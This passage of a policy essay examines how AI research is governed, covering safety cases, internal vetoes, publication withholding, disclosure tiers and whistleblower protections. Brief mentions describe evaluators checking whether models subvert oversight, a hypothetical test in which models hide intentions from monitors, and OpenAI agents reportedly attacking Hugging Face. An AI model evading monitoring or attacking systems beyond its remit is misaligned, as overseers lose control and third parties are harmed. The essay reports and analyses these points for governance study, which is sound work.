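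OpenAI has since put part of the proposal into practice. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case, and that a central system can stop the job. A researcher at OpenAI therefore cannot keep such an experiment running against the company's wishes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning.

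The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Under the proposal, no outside authority has to approve a run, whereas the funding agency must approve the virologist's grant. The developer writes the safety case, reviews it and decides whether to go ahead with the run. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published earlier that month, Lehane (2026) asked Congress on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements. Such a requirement could make it harder for a company to skip the review under pressure.

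### Harmless projects and small models

Some dangerous results come from projects that no reviewer would have reason to stop. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and three co-authors reported that software for finding medicines could also design poisons. In less than six hours, the software proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including known chemical weapons. The team made none of them, so the experiment did not test whether the new ones were as toxic as predicted or how hard they would be to produce. They ran the experiment for a conference on weapons risks and wrote that the danger had not occurred to them before.

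Anyone reviewing the researchers' original plans would have seen an ordinary drug-discovery project. The American biology policy did not yet exist, and it probably would not have stopped the exercise anyway, because the work was purely computational. A duty to reassess the work as it proceeds is more useful in such cases, but only if someone notices the danger. Researchers therefore have an important part in the review, because they know best what their software can do, though they may know little about weapons.

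Thresholds based on computing power miss other cases. Suppose a model used to take 1.6 × 10²⁶ calculations to train. The method that the five researchers discovered halves this to 0.8 × 10²⁶, so an equally capable model falls below California's threshold. Distillation can also give a small model some of the abilities of a large one. A specialised model, such as one that designs molecules, may be dangerous at a far smaller scale. Legislators could lower the threshold, but that would cover many university teams whose models pose little risk.

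The alternative is to measure what a model can do. After Amodei's November proposals, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. According to InfoCom, they would base the levels partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that the figures are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. A developer can calculate in advance how much computing power a run will use but can only forecast what the model will be able to do, so it has to repeat tests of ability as training proceeds.

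### Who can stop the work

In AI, these reviews give most of the control to the employer. Sözcü describes emails, seen by The New York Times, in which two OpenAI employees warned senior managers that the company was not properly monitoring its latest models during tests. The managers told them to run the tests as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company did not add the safeguards they wanted.

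Under the September proposal, employees in their position still could not stop a run themselves, but they would need to persuade only one of the managers with a veto. That would be an improvement if at least one of those managers were free to say no. In July, OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president responsible for both research and safety, as Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reports. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this would give safety staff an earlier say in how the company builds models. The change also means that the head of safety answers to someone whose job includes moving research forward, which could make a veto harder to use.

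A committee outside the management chain might be more independent. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier suggest in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) that an ethics board could review models and publications much as university boards review experiments on people. But they point out that such a board usually cannot force a company's directors to act. Axon, which supplies police equipment, announced plans for taser-armed drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned.

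OpenAI would find it harder to ignore its Safety and Security Committee than a purely voluntary one. Fortune (2025) reports that regulators in California and Delaware made oversight by the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI change its business structure. But OpenAI says only that the committee may oversee its safety decisions, not that each training run requires the committee's consent.

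Outside assessors can supply the evidence a veto depends on. In November, OpenAI signed agreements letting four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, examine safeguards during training and internal use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to investigate, among other things, whether training has given models an incentive to subvert oversight and whether the company would detect such attempts.

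A law could give researchers more control by requiring a safety case for each frontier training run and allowing at least one safety researcher to veto the run. It would also bar the company from dismissing a researcher for using the veto. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but their employer still decides whether to stop a run.

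## Rules on publishing or withholding findings

After the training run, the five researchers in the running example still have their cheaper training method to write up. Their company can keep it secret, whatever they think. A publication rule could let an outside body hold back a paper that the company wants to release, or make the company release a finding that it would prefer to hide. Most of the experience so far is with holding findings back, which physicists, cryptographers, virologists and AI developers have all tried, under very different arrangements for who decides.

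### Four attempts to withhold a result

In early 1939, physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron strikes it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist in New York, realised that if each split also released neutrons, these could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, perhaps one powerful enough for a bomb. He asked colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to keep their measurements from Germany by not publishing them. Enrico Fermi at Columbia University reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris did not, and in March it reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and Fermi then saw no point in staying silent and published their own results. In late April, just after the Paris group estimated how many neutrons each fission releases, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German military about a possible nuclear explosive.

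The physicists tried again in 1940, when much of Europe was at war. Gregory Breit, an American physicist, arranged for journals to send papers on uranium to a committee of scientists before printing them. Authors could refuse, but most complied. Louis Turner of Princeton, for example, wrote a paper on turning common uranium into a new material that could sustain a chain reaction, but held it back until 1946. In 1942, however, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American researchers had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to warn Stalin that this probably meant they were working on a bomb.

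The pressure on cryptographers to withhold findings came from the government rather than from their colleagues. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office can forbid an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application if a defence agency believes disclosure would harm national security. In 1978 it issued such orders to George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed an encryption device, and to the inventors of a voice scrambler in Seattle. They protested publicly, and the government lifted both orders within months. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the government, then sought researchers' cooperation. In 1981 a study group recommended that researchers voluntarily send their cryptography papers to the agency, which could request changes but not require them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Researchers who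 disagreed with the agency could still publish, and cryptography grew into a large open field.

In 2011, two groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. A board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without the details that would let others repeat the work. The journals delayed publication, and flu researchers paused such experiments for about a year. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication, partly because nobody had a workable way to share the details only with scientists who needed them. In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its advice to favour publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.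 Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

The Dutch government had more control over Fouchier than the American board did. It told him he needed an export licence to send his manuscript abroad, because European controls on goods with both civilian and military uses also cover information about dangerous pathogens. Fouchier argued that the rules exempted basic research, but he applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the requirement was lawful.

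The question of whether to withhold findings came to AI in February 2019 with OpenAI's GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, recount that the company feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, product reviews and comments. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model, then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November. By then, two master's students at Brown University had built and published their own version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, also thought OpenAI's delay was too long, since people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them.

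| Case | Who decided | What bound the others | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Each research group | Persuasion only | The Paris group published |
| Fission, 1940 | A committee of scientists | Agreement among authors and journals | It held until the government took over |
| Cryptography, 1978 | The patent office, advised by a defence agency | Law, but only for patent applicants | The government lifted both orders |
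| Cryptography, from 1981 | The author, after the agency's comments | Nothing | Open publication continued |
| H5N1, 2011–12 | Authors and journals, on a US board's advice; the Dutch government for one paper | Law in the Netherlands | Full publication |
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI | Nothing | Students released a version before OpenAI released the full model |

Legal force does not explain which of these attempts worked. The US government had statutory authority in 1978 but gave way to public protest, while Breit's committee kept important papers out of print without any legal power. The committee had two advantages that are hard to reproduce. Almost every American physicist who could do the work published in a handful of journals, and almost all of them wanted Germany to lose. AI researchers can post papers online without a journal, and they agree much less about whom they should keep their results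 from.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Even an arrangement that succeeds in withholding findings may not be worth having, since a paper that helps people do harm can also help others prevent it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe the factors that determine which effect is greater.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they could use the knowledge and whether they would get it anyway, by discovering it themselves or from one another. Publication therefore helps attackers of middling ability most, because they can apply a result but could not have found it. Which attackers benefit most also depends on what the researchers release. An insight is most useful to skilled groups that had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps those with less skill, and weights help those who cannot afford to train a model.

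Defenders, too, gain only from knowledge they did not already have. But their gain also depends on how many people will work on a remedy, whether a remedy exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

All these factors favor disclosing software flaws. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and it reaches most users as an automatic update. Attackers may well also find the flaw on their own. So it usually makes sense to tell the software's maker first and the public later. But this depends on having such a patch. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out the master key to a building from a single ordinary key and its lock. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The case for publishing is weaker still in nuclear engineering, because a blueprint for a centrifuge does not help anyone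 defend against a nuclear attack.

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI methods are often more like the locks than the software. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's trust in a voice they recognise, which nobody can patch. Software that detects synthetic speech might help, but a company would have to monitor its calls, pay for the computing and put up with false alarms. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. Researchers built a model called Grover to write fake news so that others could study it. They found that the articles its detector let through were harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector trained on many of the new articles.

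Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They do not claim that researchers should withhold those results, because their analysis leaves out other benefits of publication, such as faster science and letting outsiders see what a company is working on.

The five researchers have findings of both kinds. They can handle the security holes their model discovered like other software flaws, reporting them privately and publishing once the makers have patched them. No patch exists for the training method, and publishing it would let anyone with half the usual computing power build a similar model, including groups that could use the method but would not have found it themselves.

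The comparison with locks fits 2019, when people worried mainly about fake text, better than it fits this model. Programmers can repair software that a model breaks into, so defenders who get the model first could gain an advantage over attackers. The five asked for a six-month delay because defenders would need enough time and staff to fix the flaws it finds.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should decide whether to publish by asking which decision they would want the whole field to make, although the field has no way of making one collectively. They reject the idea that any one group should go ahead because someone else will publish the same thing, an argument researchers often make against withholding.

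### Why one publisher is enough

The 1939 attempt to withhold findings failed because one group disagreed. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects everyone, the person who most overestimates its benefits will take it. The more people who can act alone, the more likely it is that one of them will overestimate the benefits enough to act.

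Suppose n groups have made the same discovery and that publishing it would do more harm than good. If each group independently has a probability p of misjudging this and publishing, the chance that at least one group publishes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten groups and p = 0.1, that is about 65 per cent. Halving p to 0.05 still leaves a chance of about 40 per cent.

A shared rule changes the result by replacing ten separate decisions with one. The table compares three rules for ten groups. Each group has a 10 per cent chance of favouring publication when the finding is harmful (middle column) and a 90 per cent chance when it is useful (last column).

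| Rule | Chance that a harmful finding comes out | Chance that a useful finding comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Any group may publish | 65% | More than 99.9% |
| At least six of the ten must agree | About 0.015% | 99.8% |
| All ten must agree | One in ten billion | 35% |

Requiring everyone's consent keeps almost all harmful findings from being published, but it also suppresses about two-thirds of useful ones, because a single mistaken group can block publication. The majority rule does well both at stopping harmful findings and at letting useful ones through.

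These figures assume that the groups make their mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same mistaken expert, they will vote the same way and the vote adds nothing. The rule also has to cover everyone who has the finding. If it binds only seven of the groups, the probability that at least one of the other three publishes is still 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent. This is much lower than 65 per cent but far higher than 0.015 per cent.

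Bostrom and his co-authors also consider what a group can do without a rule. A researcher who learns that nine equally well-informed groups have stayed silent can treat their silence as evidence that publishing would be a mistake. But she has to know that they have the result, and groups that keep a result secret usually don't disclose that they have it.

A vote also works only if the voters have the right motives. Suppose a test shows that every leading model can hide its intentions from the people monitoring it. If the ten groups are the companies that sell those models, a majority may prefer silence for reasons unrelated to safety, and the public's best chance of learning the result would be one group willing to publish alone. A law that requires a shared decision therefore has to prevent people who would gain from secrecy from controlling that decision.

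### What researchers have said about review

Many researchers accept some kind of review before publication. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 researchers contacted in September and October 2019, 524 answered at least part of the survey. Asked whether research institutions should practise pre-publication review of work that might do harm, 20 per cent strongly agreed and 39 per cent somewhat agreed.

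This 59 per cent majority supported something fairly mild, a strong norm or policy of having "informed, substantive, and serious" discussions about the ethics of publishing. The question did not cover whether anyone should be able to block a paper, and some of them might well have objected to that. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, and they answered before the largest companies stopped describing how they build their best models.

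Among the survey respondents asked about each item, 84 per cent thought that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22 per cent thought the same of the trained model. Most would therefore have had little objection to OpenAI describing GPT-2 before releasing all of it. They would probably have objected more to keeping the five researchers' method secret, although that method may matter more to a competitor than any single model.

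NeurIPS tried a stronger form of review in 2020. Zhang and colleagues report that the conference required authors to discuss the wider impact of their work and rejected four papers on ethical grounds after consulting advisers. Rejection denies authors the conference's prestige but does not stop them from posting the paper themselves.

### Four levels of disclosure

The H5N1 dispute ended in full publication because nobody could arrange anything between publishing in full and withholding. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a four-level ladder to fill that gap. The last column of the table applies the ladder to the running example.

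| Level | What the researchers release | What the five could release |
|---|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data where the law allows, test procedures and overall results | Their tests of the model's hacking ability, and its scores |
| L1: public with redactions | The same, without dangerous prompts, weights or details of attacks, and with a logged reason | The scores, without the prompts that led the model to security holes |
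| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, for vetted outsiders on agreed terms | The model itself, for evaluators who repeat the tests |
| L3: delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for waiting; the rest later | A notice that the method exists, with details once defences are ready |

The proposal separates the evidence for a safety claim from the means of building something dangerous. Navaie compares this to medicine, where companies publish trial protocols and side effects but not how to synthesise the drug. The strictest requirements apply to claims used to justify releasing a model or to make policy, and those for early conceptual work are much lighter.

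Outsiders rarely check such claims. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its main claim. The sample is very small and one person did all the coding, but even the upper end of the study's margin of error puts the share of papers citing such a check at only about 28 per cent. Controlled access could help, because it lets evaluators test a claim without releasing the model to the public.

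Delayed release is harder to get right. Competitors would learn from the notice that a cheaper method exists and is worth looking for, much as Flyorov inferred from the missing fission papers that the research had become secret. The five might do better to announce what their model can do without mentioning the method. Navaie wrote the ladder for safety research, so the proposal would not oblige them to disclose a method that mainly makes models cheaper to build.

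### Safety reasons and business reasons

Navaie's ladder lets researchers withhold material because it is dangerous or because it is commercially valuable. Google DeepMind's publication policy shows how broadly the commercial reason can apply. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had made it harder to publish, and other outlets relayed the details. According to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), researchers needed several approvals, and some papers faced a six-month embargo. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company blocked some papers entirely.

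These accounts all come from one newspaper's interviews, but it spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers also said the company had held back work in which Google's models performed worse than others, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Safety could be a reason to delay a paper on a rival's weaknesses if the rival has not yet fixed them, but it is hard to think of a safety reason for hiding a poor score.

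Researchers who dislike such rules can leave. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind over 12 months, a quarter went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI, according to data from Zeki, a firm that tracks the movement of technical talent (Fortune, 2026). Zeki's researchers think the stricter policy may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions, though they can show only that the departures coincided with it. Departures may persuade managers to relax the rules, but researchers who leave do not gain the right to publish what their old employer keeps secret.

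OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, training data, computing power and training method. The company cited both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important. Four years earlier, OpenAI had said it was being cautious with GPT-2 because of possible misuse.

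Companies may withhold findings as well as methods. In December 2025, WIRED reported claims from people familiar with OpenAI that it had become more reluctant to publish research on how AI might harm the economy. Research on job losses does not help anyone build a weapon, so that risk is not a reason to withhold it. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over what evaluators publish about their models because they were worried about trade secrets.

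All this supports the criticism that safety review can become an excuse for suppressing findings. A reviewer who calls a paper dangerous is hard to contradict because critics cannot see the passages that would settle the argument. A law requiring safety review before publication could make this worse by giving managers who already want to suppress a result a respectable way to do it.

Navaie anticipates this and proposes a procedure for every restriction on safety grounds. A committee must include at least one independent safety reviewer and, in most cases, an outside expert. It must state in writing who could misuse the material, how they could do so, how much harm that would do, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, which level of the ladder applies, and when it will reconsider. A public log records the kinds of material withheld, the date for reconsidering and the committee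 members' names. Anyone who thinks the restriction is too broad or out of date can demand a second review, and at least half of the new committee must have had no part in the original decision.

The requirement to describe a possible misuse is probably the most useful part. A DeepMind manager who wanted to hide a poor score would struggle to say who could misuse it, and would have to attach their own name to the attempt. The date for reconsidering also matters, because the reason for secrecy often no longer applies once software makers have patched the flaws.

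But the procedure covers only restrictions made for safety, so a company could avoid it by calling the same result a trade secret. The committee is also less independent in a company, where the company's own safety team can replace the outside expert when the knowledge is proprietary, although claims about reducing catastrophic risk still require a named external reviewer. Navaie's code is also voluntary, so no company has to convene a committee.

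A statute could close some of these gaps by requiring companies to say whether they are withholding a safety finding because it is dangerous or because it is valuable, and to let a regulator see the full version in either case. The five researchers would then know that at least one outsider could read their findings, but they still would not decide whether the public could read them.

### Credit for a discovery

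Researchers also want others to know that a finding is theirs. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found an unusual enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the model with the discovery, made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes.

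The search was for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents spent 21 hours on genetic data, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most interesting. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and Anthropic had not published the work in a peer-reviewed journal.

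Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They had not published their findings, but The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes with Claude while using it for his research. His group had also given it an unpublished analysis of the same experimental data that Anthropic's agents later used. Mestre feared that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. The company replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them.

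Mestre's records seem to show that he used Claude extensively in this research, but not that Anthropic's agents learned anything from it. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that they did. Mestre allowed that it could be a coincidence, and another scientist said that many people in the field already knew of the enzymes from him. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and it claimed only to have discovered the repeating pattern beside it. Mestre says his group found that pattern more than a year earlier. Settling the matter would require examining what the agents did and what their model was trained on, and Anthropic holds those records.

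Safety rules do not help with a dispute like this, because a safety reviewer would want to know whether the enzyme could be dangerous, not who saw it first. Publication rules can make such disputes more common, because a researcher who accepts a six-month delay may lose the credit to someone who does not. That gives every group a reason to publish early, which raises p in the calculation above and makes a harmful finding more likely to become public.

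Researchers can protect their claim to a discovery without publishing it. The journal that received Turner's paper on uranium in 1940 published it in 1946 and printed the original date of receipt. A researcher today can post a cryptographic hash of her manuscript, a short string computed from the file. Nobody can reconstruct the text from the hash, but once she releases the manuscript, anyone can check that the two match. Mestre could have used a hash to prove when he had his result, but it would not have shown whether Claude's agents had learned it from him.

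## Researchers' rights to refuse, report and publish

Mestre could at least choose when to publish, because he works at a university. The five researchers in the running example gave up that choice when they signed their employment contracts. Whistleblower laws restore a small part of that choice by protecting employees who warn the authorities, and researchers who are hard to replace can sometimes bargain for more. Academics and outside evaluators have no employment contract with the company, but they may still need its permission or access to its model to do their work.

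### What the employer owns

Under US patent law, an invention first belongs to the person who made it. Technology companies therefore have new employees sign a clause that transfers their future inventions to the company. Companies don't need such a clause for copyright, because the law treats the employer as the author of any code or paper that employees write as part of their job. The company in the running example can claim the training method, the code that carries it out and the draft paper describing it, and the weights are on its own servers.

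California limits these clauses. An employer cannot claim an invention that an employee developed entirely in her own time and without the company's equipment or trade secrets, unless it relates to the employer's business or research. Even if one of the five had thought of the method at home on a Sunday, the company could probably claim it, because training AI models is its business.

Confidentiality clauses cover many things that nobody could patent, such as test results, plans and conversations in meetings, and they usually continue after the employee leaves. Trade secret law also lets a company sue a former employee who reveals or uses valuable information that it took reasonable steps to protect. California courts refuse to enforce most clauses that stop people joining a competitor, so the five researchers could move to a rival. They could take their general skills but not the method,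 although it is hard to stop researchers using what they remember about which experiments failed.

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Chuck Grassley's office, argues that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements still discourage AI employees from taking their concerns to the federal government.

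Federal law has made one general exception since 2016, which lets an employee reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if her only purpose is to report a suspected violation of the law. This helps her if the company has lied to a regulator, but not if it is about to do something dangerous that is still legal, which is common when a technology is newer than the rules for it.

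### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 covers some of these legal dangers. Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* gives January 1, 2026 as the date it takes effect. AGORA, a database of AI laws, includes the full text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The new protections apply to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A colleague who tests the model for dangerous abilities would qualify. Even though the five know the model better than almost anyone, they might not qualify, because their job is to make training cheaper. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, but it protects reports of illegal conduct, not reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal.

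A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things. Either the developer has broken SB 53's rules on frontier models, or its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must be foreseeable and must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of these ways:

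- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

The main worry about the model in the running example is that it will help people break into computers, but the law covers only cyberattacks that a model conducts largely by itself. A tester who saw the model break into a network unaided could report that it might do the same on a huge scale. If she had only seen it help a human attacker, the law might not protect her, however much damage the attacker could do.

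A covered employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and outside safety groups are not on the list. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports each quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, counts the anonymous channel and the duty to post employees' rights in the workplace among the law's useful features.

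If a company punishes a researcher who made a report, she has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than hers, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. A court can temporarily block the retaliation if it has reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. In deciding, it must consider whether the punishment would frighten her colleagues. The order stays in force during an appeal. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers' fees.

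This protects her job better than her ability to inform the public. California exempts these reports from its public-records law, so the state may learn what she found without the public learning it. The attorney general can pass the reports to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies, and from January 2027 must publish an anonymised yearly summary.

### The European directive and the bill in Congress

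The European Union lets whistleblowers go public in some circumstances. Its 2019 whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff, who can report to a public authority without telling the company first. They need reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true. If the employer acts against them afterwards, it has to prove that it had another reason. No contract can waive these rights.

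A whistleblower can go to the press if she has reported a breach to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She can do so immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. If she learned that her company was about to post a model's weights online in violation of the AI Act, she would have a good argument for going to the press at once, because thousands of people might have copies by the time an authority replied.

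Under the EU whistleblower directive, a researcher needs a breach to report, but because of the AI Act's research exemptions, a reckless experiment may not violate any rule. The directive also takes effect through each member state's own law, so it is far more useful to a researcher in Paris than to one in San Francisco.

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group of senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on May 15, 2025. It would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations, and Grassley's office says it covers both current and former employees. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill to support it. The bill was still in that committee in June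 2026, when LegisLetter's *S. 1792* listed six cosponsors, only one of whom sat on the committee. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Reporting, refusing and stopping a release

A researcher with the right to report a danger can warn someone else, who may do nothing. If she also has the right to refuse, she can keep her own work out of a project she thinks is dangerous, but her colleagues can carry on without her. She would need a veto to stop the system's release. The table shows which of these powers the laws in force give researchers.

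| Law | Report to an authority | Tell the public | Refuse the work | Veto a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's new protections | Yes, for covered employees | No | No | No |
| California's general whistleblower law | Yes, for suspected violations of law | No | Only if the work would break the law | No |
| EU directive, applied to the AI Act | Yes, for breaches of the Act | In limited cases | No | No |

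SB 53 may make California's narrow right to refuse more useful, because it requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it has published. If a manager told a researcher to skip a test that the company had promised in its framework, she could argue that skipping it would violate state law, and that the company therefore could not punish her for refusing. A court would have to accept that argument. The company could also avoid the obligation to run the test by weakening the framework, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

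American workplace-safety rules also protect some refusals, but only when workers face a serious danger themselves. A virologist could use them if her laboratory had no working protective equipment. They wouldn't cover the five, who work at desks and whose model might harm people elsewhere.

Even a strong right to refuse would give a researcher acting alone little control. Suppose the remaining work on the model takes ten person-months, so the five researchers can finish it in two months. If one of them refuses, the other four can finish in two and a half. If all five refuse and the company needs six months to find and train replacements who work equally fast, the model comes out six months late, which is the delay the researchers asked for. Refusal therefore gives researchers control only when enough of them refuse together and the company cannot quickly replace them.

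A legal right to refuse would still be easier to justify than a veto, because it does not let one researcher overrule everyone else. Critics usually object that employees might present ordinary disagreements as safety concerns. Legislators could address this by requiring researchers to give a written reason and letting the company move them to other work at the same pay.

### What staff have won by bargaining

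Frontier developers find some researchers very hard to replace. In autumn 2026, Axios described a small group of scientists who regularly clash with their companies' strategies in public. According to a Russian summary by 72news.ru, their pay packages reach hundreds of millions of dollars, and the companies need their leading scientists' approval for any deal with the Trump administration, one another or foreign governments. The summary also says researchers helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working more closely with legislators in several states. A source close to the administration complained that the researchers had "castrated" the company.

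This is some evidence that researchers have influence, though an official annoyed with OpenAI had a reason to exaggerate it. OpenAI also had other reasons to change its approach after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Researchers' influence depends on their scarcity, so mostly a few stars have it, and it could shrink if AI takes over more of the research.

Researchers can lose this influence quickly. On October 1, OpenAI dismissed Balesni and his colleagues Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. After a news story in September about the design of Astra, OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The Wall Street Journal reports that investigators suspected that Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, was the story's source, and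 that some of the three had set their messages to him to disappear. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information.

OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why they were fired. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes Korbak as writing that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once, and that she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access. OpenAI replied that it had found a breach of trust beyond what the three described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It did not explain the breach, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

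SB 53 would give the researchers only partial protection. Balesni's conversation with a senior executive might count as a protected report if it had been about a catastrophic risk. Messages to Greenblatt would not count, because he worked for neither OpenAI nor the government. The researchers would therefore have a weak case if OpenAI fired them over the messages. If they could show that an internal warning contributed to the firing, OpenAI would have to meet the higher standard of proof.

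The case may also affect people who kept their jobs. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. The three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi considers this a key early test of whether the company means to keep its culture open. The request is sensible whoever is right about the dismissals, because employees who have to guess what is allowed will avoid even permitted conversations. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI had already dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

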